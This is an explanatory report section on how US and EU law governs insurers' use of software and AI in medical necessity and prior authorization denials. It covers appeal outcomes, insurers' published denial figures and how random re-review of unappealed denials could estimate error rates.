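A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage plans to base each medical necessity decision on Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. If Medicare's criteria are incomplete, a plan may add its own, but it must publish them and the evidence behind them. The rule's text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

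The memo applies this to software like nH Predict. A plan may predict how long a patient will stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" her care. The plan must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs care at that level. If Margaret belonged to a Medicare Advantage plan, the plan couldn't lawfully have ended her coverage on day 17 just because the model predicted 17 days. It could still have used the prediction to schedule her reassessment for day 17.

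CMS also wrote that plans should check software for bias before using it and may not let the software change the published criteria over time. If a patient files a fast appeal when her nursing coverage ends, the plan has to explain its decision in detail and prove it was correct, so she doesn't have to disprove a software estimate she has never seen.

The government proposed further rules on bias in these plans' AI in 2024, but the Trump administration did not finalize them, KFF reports.

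### Deadlines, reasons and published figures

A separate rule, summarised in a CMS (2024) fact sheet, covers prior authorization by Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Since January 2026, all these payers have had to give a specific reason for every denial, and all except marketplace plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. The rule doesn't cover drugs, so it wouldn't have helped the Pennsylvania children who waited for ADHD medicine.

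CMS declined to define the "specific reason" that payers must give when they deny prior authorization, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. The agency's examples include a citation to the coverage criteria and a narrative explanation of why the care isn't necessary. Software can produce the citation instantly, but the explanation would help a patient far more.

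If a Medicare Advantage plan misses its deadline for a decision, a federal regulation treats the delay as a denial. The patient can then appeal without waiting for a letter, though few patients are likely to know this.

Payers must also publish yearly figures, the first of which were due by 31 March 2026. *New CMS Interoperability & Prior Auth Final Rule Effective in 2026* lists these as the shares of requests approved, denied and approved after appeal, and the average time to a decision. Payers combine all services in these figures, which makes them less useful. For example, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate did not show the jump in its post-acute denials.

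### California's SB 1120 and the laws that followed

California went further in a law that took effect in January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may make that decision, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers any algorithm "or other software tool", so Cigna's claim that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm wouldn't exempt PxDx, even if true.

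The law also forbids software to base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Because of the word "solely", a vendor could argue that the law still allows a model to predict one patient's recovery from other patients' recoveries if the model also uses that patient's own age and diagnosis.

California's older notice rules also apply. An insurer that refuses, delays or changes care must explain why to the patient in writing and state which criteria it used. It must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If it can't decide in time, it must say what is missing and when it expects to decide, which makes it harder to refuse care by not responding. It can't stop care already under way until the treating doctor has agreed on a care plan.

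Federal anti-discrimination law also applies to the tools many insurers use for prior authorization and medical necessity reviews. Under 2024 federal rules described in the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), an insurer that receives federal money must keep looking for the risk that such a tool discriminates by race, sex, age or disability, and reduce it. These checks should catch software that treats low spending as a sign of good health, as the hospital model did with Black patients.

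Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table groups the main requirements in state law. Some states have several.

| Requirement | Examples | What an insurer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not be the sole basis for a denial | Nebraska, Iowa | Have a clinician approve the denial that software recommends |
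| A clinician must exercise independent judgement | Arizona, Utah | Show the clinician the software's recommendation first |
| Software may not make a denial, even in part | Texas | Use software for administrative support |
| The insurer must disclose or report its use of AI | Alabama, Utah, Washington | Use AI widely, as long as it says so |
| A person must review a decision to pay a bill at a lower rate | Illinois (from 2028), Indiana | Use software to pick out the bills |

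Summaries of these laws can make them sound stronger than they are. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes four laws from 2025 as prohibiting payers from using AI to deny care. But according to the American Medical Association, the final version of Arizona's law only requires a medical director to review each denial without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This may be better than a ban on AI denials, since it also covers bad recommendations from people, such as nurses.

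Texas has the strictest wording. A reviewer there may not use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". It's unclear whether a doctor who refuses more days after reading a software-predicted length of stay has used the software to make part of the denial.

Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a human review in which a suitably trained clinician "participates", according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). It also bars AI from superseding that clinician's judgement. Iowa lets software do the initial review of any request.

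### Patients whom state law can't reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA exempts these "self-insured" plans from most state insurance law, and KFF says most workers with employer coverage are in one. States can still regulate the policies that other employers buy from insurers, so InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* overstates the exemption when it applies it to all 156 million people with employer coverage.

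State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage either, as the patients suing UnitedHealth found. So SB 1120 may not protect a Californian who works for a big company or her 80-year-old mother in a Medicare Advantage plan, though it does protect a self-employed neighbour with his own policy. California's Medicaid plans have to follow the new provisions only if the state gets any federal approval it needs.

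The federal rule on individual assessment at least covers the mother. For the daughter, ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when software reviews the claim. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds, but the pledge is voluntary.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to restrict state regulation of AI. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

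Congress can override state laws, and the administration has asked it to override "cumbersome" ones on AI but leave general consumer protections in place. A bipartisan House draft reported in June would stop states from regulating AI development (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At about the same time, lawmakers proposed a measure on AI in health insurance (PYMNTS, 2026, *Congress Returns With Sweeping AI Bills Targeting Superintelligence, Health Insurance*). As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these.

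The House draft would probably leave SB 1120 in force, because the state law governs how insurers use software, not how vendors develop it. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law also generally doesn't displace state insurance laws unless it specifically concerns insurance, though Congress can pass one that does.

### What the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on uses it lists as "high-risk". These include software for emergency patient triage, and software that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for health care services and whether to reduce or withdraw those services.

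The high-risk list covers private health insurers' software only for assessing customers' risk and setting prices. Software that sets a customer's premium is therefore high-risk, but software that refuses them physiotherapy isn't, unless the insurer is acting for a public authority. Software that refuses care is more likely to be covered when one of Germany's public sickness funds uses it. Software that double-books outpatient appointments isn't on the list.

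A vendor must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and reverse its output. The hospital or agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

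A European government that copied Australia's ban on overrides would probably break the EU AI Act's duty to give human overseers the necessary authority. It could avoid the problem by using fixed rules, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

None of this helps patients yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The right to an explanation applies only to systems on the high-risk list, so patients probably can't rely on it before then either. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

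### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers private insurers as well as governments, and simple automated rules as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could seemingly avoid this by having a person sign off on each decision.

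In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid explaining automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA described its method to her in general terms but kept secret how it weighted each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would officially have made no decision.

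The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that predicts nursing stays for an insurer. If the insurer's reviewers nearly always followed the prediction, the vendor might have to justify it to the patient. But the ruling was about credit, and the court set no percentage for too much reliance. Judges would also have to look at what the reviewers did with the files, since frequent agreement may only mean that the software is accurate.

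If an insurer runs its own software, what the law requires depends on whether its reviewers take a real part in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. When the decision uses health data, a contract alone isn't enough, and the insurer needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Germany has a specific exception that lets insurers automatically grant a claim in full, or refuse one by applying binding fee schedules for treatment. A customer who doesn't get everything she claimed can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

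In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's credit scoring in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the software used their data. A company can't withhold that account just by citing trade secrets, as Idaho did with its budget formula. It must show the material it says is secret to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

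### The rules at each stage

| Stage | Medicare Advantage | California | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Check for bias and publish any added criteria | Disclose the software in written policies and keep it open to inspection | Test it, document it and manage its risks | Assess the risks to the people affected |
| At the decision | Assess the individual patient, with a professional reviewing each medical necessity denial | Leave medical necessity to a licensed clinician | Give oversight to someone able to overrule the system | Make no solely automated decision without an exception |
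| In the notice | A specific reason | Reasons, criteria and, for the doctor, a name to call | Notice of the system's use, and an explanation on request | Meaningful information about the logic |
| On appeal | The plan must justify ending post-acute care | A grievance, with the clinician's reasons in hand | No appeal against the decision itself | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| Public reporting | Yearly totals for all services | Written policies, on request | Entry in an EU database | None |

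American rules focus on denials of care. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen would require a human to sign off on what the AI proposes. If a law only bars AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, an insurer could argue that a doctor's one-second click is enough to comply. California at least requires clinicians to consider the patient's history, which a regulator could check against records of which files they opened.

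The rules address approvals much less than denials. eviCore could raise its approval threshold and send more requests to its reviewers without software denying any of them. California and Iowa restrict software from delaying care as well as denying it, but it is unclear whether sending a request to a human queue counts as a delay.

KFF notes that nearly all the state laws are about medical necessity and may not cover a finding that the plan excludes the treatment. An insurer could therefore let software reject a claim as excluded, even if only a clinician could reject the same claim as medically unnecessary.

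### Few penalties so far

No American regulator appears to have fined a health insurer specifically for breaking a rule on automated denials. Many of the rules are new, and violations are hard to detect. If an unlawful shortcut saved an insurer $100 a claim and regulators caught one case in 1,000, the fine would have to exceed $100,000 for each case caught to make the shortcut unprofitable. California can penalize a health plan for each violation, and wilful violations are crimes, but InsuranceNewsNet reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines.

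Better reporting could raise the chance of detection. Washington now requires insurers to report what share of their prior authorization denials were made with the help of AI, though an insurer that runs every request through software might truthfully report 100%. Maryland's approach may work better. Insurers there must report their denials every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase whether or not AI caused it.

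European regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 22. Actual fines in health care have been much smaller. In December 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined three local health authorities €55,000 each for using an algorithm to sort patients by their risk of Covid complications, without a proper legal basis and without telling them.

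Fines don't compensate patients, and California's go into a state fund. Many states considered bills in 2026 on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed when Manatt Health published *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Patients did get money in one federal case under ERISA, in which the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging whether each treatment was necessary. The case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that set up a fund for people whose claims the company had wrongly denied.

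## What makes a rationing decision contestable in practice?

Regulators rarely punish automated denials, so a patient who wants one reversed usually has to challenge it herself. A decision is contestable if she can find out about it, understand it, dispute it and get it changed while the care would still help. In the 1990s, when American insurers were under attack for refusing expensive treatments, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential account of what fair refusals require, which they called accountability for reasonableness.

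### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

Daniels and Sabin thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about who should get scarce care, so they proposed four conditions for making a decision legitimate even to someone who lost by it. First, the decision-maker must make its reasons public. Second, fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money. Third, people must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-maker must revise its policy when better evidence or arguments turn up. Fourth, somebody must enforce the other three conditions. The encyclopedia entry *Accountability for reasonableness* places the theory between explicit and implicit rationing, because it requires decision-makers to reason openly but not to fix a principle beforehand.

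| Condition | For software that predicts nursing stays | For a liver score |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Tell the patient how many days it predicted and how staff used the number | Publish the formula, and why it counts only five years |
| Relevant reasons | End coverage because she no longer needs daily skilled care, not because of a savings target | Defend the five-year limit to the young patients who lose by it |
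| Revision | Let an outsider restore her coverage in time, and fix the model if its estimates keep misleading staff | Let patients correct wrong data, and update the formula |
| Enforcement | Check denials that nobody appealed | Make the organ service carry out changes it has agreed to |

Critics ask who counts as fair-minded. An insurer may say that any reasonable person wants lower premiums, while a dying patient may say that no reasonable person would put a price on her last year. Choosing between them requires the kind of principle the theory was supposed to do without, but if both views are accepted, almost any reason will pass. This is a problem for choices like the five-year limit, where both sides have relevant reasons. It matters less when a payer sends more requests to review because it has saved less than planned, since that reason has nothing to do with any patient's need.

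The theory may also be unrealistic when the parties have unequal power. After studying how hospitals set priorities, Jennifer Gibson and two colleagues proposed a fifth condition in 2005, that the process should offset differences in power between participants. The reasons made public may also not be the real ones. A denial letter can cite the right coverage rule but leave out the threshold that sent the request to a reviewer.

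A fair process is also not enough when the patient has a right to the care. Margaret's insurer owed her nine more days of nursing, however well it explained its decision. For her, an appeal is a way to get the correct decision, so it makes sense to judge each remedy by how many wrong decisions it corrects and how soon.

### Who wins an independent medical review?

In California, members of most health plans can ask the state for an independent medical review when a plan refuses, changes or delays care as medically unnecessary or experimental. Doctors from outside the plan decide the case. The review is free to the patient, and if the patient wins, the plan must provide the care. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report* counts 3,477 reviews resolved that year. Reviewers overturned the plan's decision in 51% of them and upheld it in 27%. In the other 22%, the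 plan reversed its own decision.

The department says that about 73% of members who asked for a review got the care. But that figure leaves out some 1,700 cases that the department closed without a review, for example because the member hadn't yet complained to the plan or didn't answer a request for information. If those cases are included, patients won care through the programme in about half of all cases.

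Hardly anyone uses it, though, with only 1.4 reviews for every 10,000 members. Blue Shield of California had 5.6 per 10,000, and L.A. Care, which mostly serves people on Medicaid, had 0.2. Medicaid members can ask for a state hearing instead, which may explain some of the gap. Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members, had 0.4. Kaiser may deny less care, or its doctors may not order care it wouldn't cover, so there is no denial to review. The Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) discusses a new book on insurance denials, which argues that the work of fighting insurers widens health disparities.

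Like an insurer's overturn rate, the 73% is a poor guide to how many of the plans' decisions are wrong. Such rates can differ greatly between review programmes. Maximus, the company that runs these reviews, also runs California's reviews for injured workers. Reviewers there overturned only 10.2% of treatment denials in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations (2026).

The two programmes attract different cases. The workers' programme received 201,037 applications in 2025, and CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from an insurers' research institute, points to high-volume providers as a driver of disputes. A medical office that sends every refusal to review will lose most of them, while a father who fights a plan for months over his son's autism therapy probably has a good case. Reviewers of workers' claims also rely mainly on a state treatment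 schedule. New York's overturn rate falls between those of the two programmes. Outside reviewers there overturned 46.7% of the denials in 51,394 cases closed between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*.

Reviewers in the workers' programme can handle large numbers of cases quickly. They issued 152,351 decisions in 2025, on average six to seven days after receiving the records (Insurance Journal, 2026). Waiting for the records adds to that time. Reviews also cost money, and Maximus raised its rates for the health plan programme by 10% in January 2026, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (2025).

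A patient who wins an appeal may still have to wait for the plan to comply. California gives a plan five working days after its denial is reversed to pay for past care and authorize future care, and the state's Department of Managed Health Care fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for paying late. The department fined Anthem another $500,000 for failing to acknowledge and answer 17 complaints from a member with cancer, who had called ten times about chemotherapy the plan hadn't authorized.

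### Keeping the care while an appeal runs

For a patient already in a nursing home, even a week is too long to wait, but Medicare's fast appeals are much quicker. A Medicare Advantage plan must give her at least two days' notice before it stops paying, and she has until noon on the day before coverage ends to appeal to the Quality Improvement Organization. The organization must decide by the end of the day after it receives the information it needs.

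But the plan doesn't have to pay for the days in between unless she wins. If Margaret's appeal runs two days past the end of her coverage, she risks $800 by staying. Patients with a good chance of winning could leave because they can't risk the bill.

Medicare gives hospital patients better protection: a patient who appeals her discharge in time pays only her usual share of the costs of staying through noon on the day after the decision. People on Medicaid can generally keep a service until their hearing if they appeal before the cut takes effect, though the state may try to recover the cost of that service if they lose.

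An insurer could fairly object that free days encourage hopeless appeals. Suppose 100 nursing home patients appeal, each appeal adds two days at $400 a day, and half of them win. The insurer pays $80,000, but it owed $40,000 of that anyway. The other $40,000 lets the 50 patients who were right appeal without risking a bill for those days. That seems worth paying, at least when the appeal takes days rather than months.

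### Software that writes the appeal

Patients and doctors now use AI to write appeals. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026), a newsletter summary of a *TIME* article, lists Fight Health Insurance, which is free, and Claimable, which charges about $40 per appeal. These tools can use public records. California has published all its independent review decisions since 2001, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*. If a reviewer rejected a plan's demand for an X-ray before an MRI, the software can reuse that reviewer's reasoning in another patient's appeal.

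It is much less clear how often the letters work. Unell reports success rates from about 35% in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act to over 80% in Medicare Advantage, but those rates cover appeals of all kinds. Even a high success rate among one tool's customers would be weak evidence that the letters help, since people who pay $40 to appeal may have strong cases. Researchers could test this by offering the tool to a random half of patients with new denials and counting how many in each half eventually got the care. The study would also include people who would otherwise have given up.

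Insurers can answer these letters with software of their own. *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (*Health Affairs*, January 2026), by Michelle Mello and colleagues at Stanford, warns about this. The paper looked at 21 AI tools and described payers automating denials while doctors and hospitals automate appeals, BenefitsPRO (2026) reports. One fear is that cheaper reviews will "supercharge a flawed process" (Stanford HAI, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*). Mello also worries that software trained on past decisions will copy their mistakes, though she told KFF Health News that the team had found "real positives" too (*As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*).

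AI might make wrongful denials less profitable by making appeals easier. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients appealed 11.5% of denials and won 81% of those appeals. At those rates, an insurer that refuses $1,000 of care keeps about $907 on average. If AI raised the share appealed to 60% and patients won just as often, the insurer would keep about $515. Patients would probably win less often, because the additional appeals would include weaker cases, but the insurer would still have less reason to refuse care when it expects to lose the appeal.

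Payers and providers both risk spending more to reach the same decisions. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an arms race in which each side profits from escalating while total costs rise. A patient whose doctor can't afford the software could do worse than before, particularly if insurers come to expect a ten-page letter with citations.

### What insurers' 2026 figures revealed

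Outsiders can compare companies and types of insurance using the figures that insurers had to publish by March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these figures from 14 large insurers. The table covers non-urgent requests in 2025. Managed care plans are private plans that states hire to run Medicaid, and marketplace plans are sold through HealthCare.gov.

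| Type of insurance | Requests denied | Range across insurers | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5–17% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 2–23% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 3–25% | 43% |

Before this, no uniform federal figures existed for the last two groups. The median response time was about a day in all three, well within the legal limits. But a median doesn't show how many answers were late, and insurers don't have to publish that number.

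Insurers also don't have to give the number of requests, which can make the percentages misleading. In April, KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) found that UnitedHealthcare reported a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage. In August, KFF calculated that the company denied 17% of non-urgent requests. KFF doesn't explain the difference, but its method could account for part of it, because without the number of requests it had to weight each Medicare contract by its membership.

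Suppose an insurer has two contracts with equal membership. It receives 1,000 requests under one and denies 4%, and receives 100 under the other and denies 30%. The average denial rate weighted by membership is 17%, but the insurer denied only 70 of the 1,100 requests, or 6.4%. For the same reason, the 12% in the table isn't good evidence that Medicare Advantage denials have jumped since 2024, when KFF could count the requests and found that insurers denied 7.7% of them.

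A low denial rate may also just mean that an insurer requires approval for things it nearly always approves. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF found that insurers with more requests per member denied a smaller share of them, so members of different plans faced a similar number of denials. An insurer that exempts its most reliable doctors from prior authorization may look harsher, because its denial rate then counts only the other doctors' requests.

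The published figures leave out the type of care, the reasons for denials and all prescription drugs. They can also miss partial refusals, such as when a patient asks for 20 therapy sessions and gets eight. Silna, which sells AI software to health care providers, found that large insurers fully denied fewer than 1% of requests in its data but only partly approved about 15% of those for physical, occupational and speech therapy, according to Axios' *Why prior authorization woes haven't disappeared* (2026).

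More detailed figures have already changed policy in Massachusetts. In 2025 the state made insurers submit counts for each type of service, including drugs. It then banned prior authorization for many kinds of in-network care, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients, which had high approval rates. A proposed federal rule would add counts and drugs to the national figures, but would not break them down by type of service.

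Request-level data can also show which patients are affected. HHS OIG found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. There may be a good reason for the difference, but no one can ask for it without first seeing the difference. The inspector general wants Medicare to regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The figures, published in June 2026, covered June 2024. An insurers' advocacy group called them outdated, saying that plans had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations (MedCity News (2026)). Regular collection would also address that complaint by providing more recent figures.

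### Two hundred denials that nobody appealed

None of these figures shows how many denials were wrong. A regulator can find out by drawing unappealed denials at random and having independent doctors decide them again. Suppose it draws 200 from one insurer and the doctors find that 30 were wrong. The estimated error rate is $\hat{p} = 30/200 = 15\%$, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

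The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. If the insurer issued 100,000 denials that nobody appealed, probably 10,000 to 20,000 of them were wrong.

Based on the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Reviewing 200 unappealed denials would narrow that range considerably. If 15% of them were wrong, the estimated share for all denials would be $0.093 + 0.885 \times 0.15$, or about 23%, with a range of 18% to 27%.

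The margin of error depends on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on the size of the insurer. Halving it would take 800 files instead of 200. If each re-review cost $300 (an invented figure), the total would rise from $60,000 to $240,000, which a company with 100,000 denials could easily afford. A regulator that also wanted an error rate for each type of care would need a separate sample for each.

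The doctors who re-review the files will also make mistakes, which the margin of error doesn't include. If they caught every wrong denial but also marked 5% of the correct ones as wrong, finding 30 wrong denials out of 200 would point to a true error rate of about 10.5%, not 15%. To reduce these mistakes, two doctors could read each file separately, without knowing what the insurer decided, and a third could settle their disagreements.

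The inspector general's 2022 audit, which sampled from all denials, not only unappealed ones, also identified causes. The physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022) lists them as clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't use, demands for unnecessary documents, and human and computer errors. An insurer can act on findings like these, but it can learn little from an overturn rate about what to fix.

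Insurers could try to keep denials out of the sample, for example by approving only half the sessions or by asking for records until the doctor withdraws the request. The regulator should therefore sample from all requests that weren't approved in full and on time. Sampling also works for care that nobody formally refuses. A clinic could reread a random sample of the messages its software marked as routine, or check how long double-booked patients waited.

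### Trade secrets, logs and the next patient

A reviewer can reassess a denial using the patient's records and the insurer's decision, without the source code, so trade secrecy is no reason to refuse a second review. Finding out why the software went wrong may require examining its inner workings. A regulator can do that confidentially, much as the judge in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict works but let it withhold the code.

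Publishing the approval criteria will lead some doctors to write whatever gets a request through. But a doctor who knows that Medicare requires six weeks of physiotherapy before approval can also make sure the patient has had it, which is the purpose of the rule. Random checks on approved requests would catch some of the false ones.

Auditors also need to know what the software did when each request was decided. California audits each plan it licenses every three years, and a vendor may have changed its model many times between audits. For every request, a payer should keep the input data, the model version, the score, the threshold in force, and what the reviewer decided and when. Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias, according to Stanford HAI. Keeping these logs would cost little compared with reviewing the requests, though they contain medical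 information and need protecting.

Patients can use this kind of evidence best when they complain together. A young person waiting for a liver could say only that she had waited a long time, but the seven patient organisations that complained about the score could cite figures for whole age groups.

Winning one patient's appeal may not help the next patient. When a California reviewer overturns a denial, the plan must authorize that member's treatment. A bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session proposed fining plans for each reversal above a threshold. It counted plans' own reversals as well as reviewers', so a plan couldn't avoid the fine by reversing a denial just before a reviewer did.

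A payer could also be required to look for similar cases whenever it loses a case. This is easy when the cause is a rule or a software error. For example, the insurer whose software used the wrong taxpayer number identified 163 other claims that might have the same fault. After Blue Shield of California illegally charged members for contraceptive care, it paid 334 of them $228,254, including interest and penalties, on top of a $250,000 fine. With good logs, a payer could do the same for everyone affected by a faulty version of a model, without waiting for them to complain. Similar cases are harder to find when the mistake was one doctor's judgement about one patient, but the payer can still have another doctor reread a sample of the first doctor's denials.
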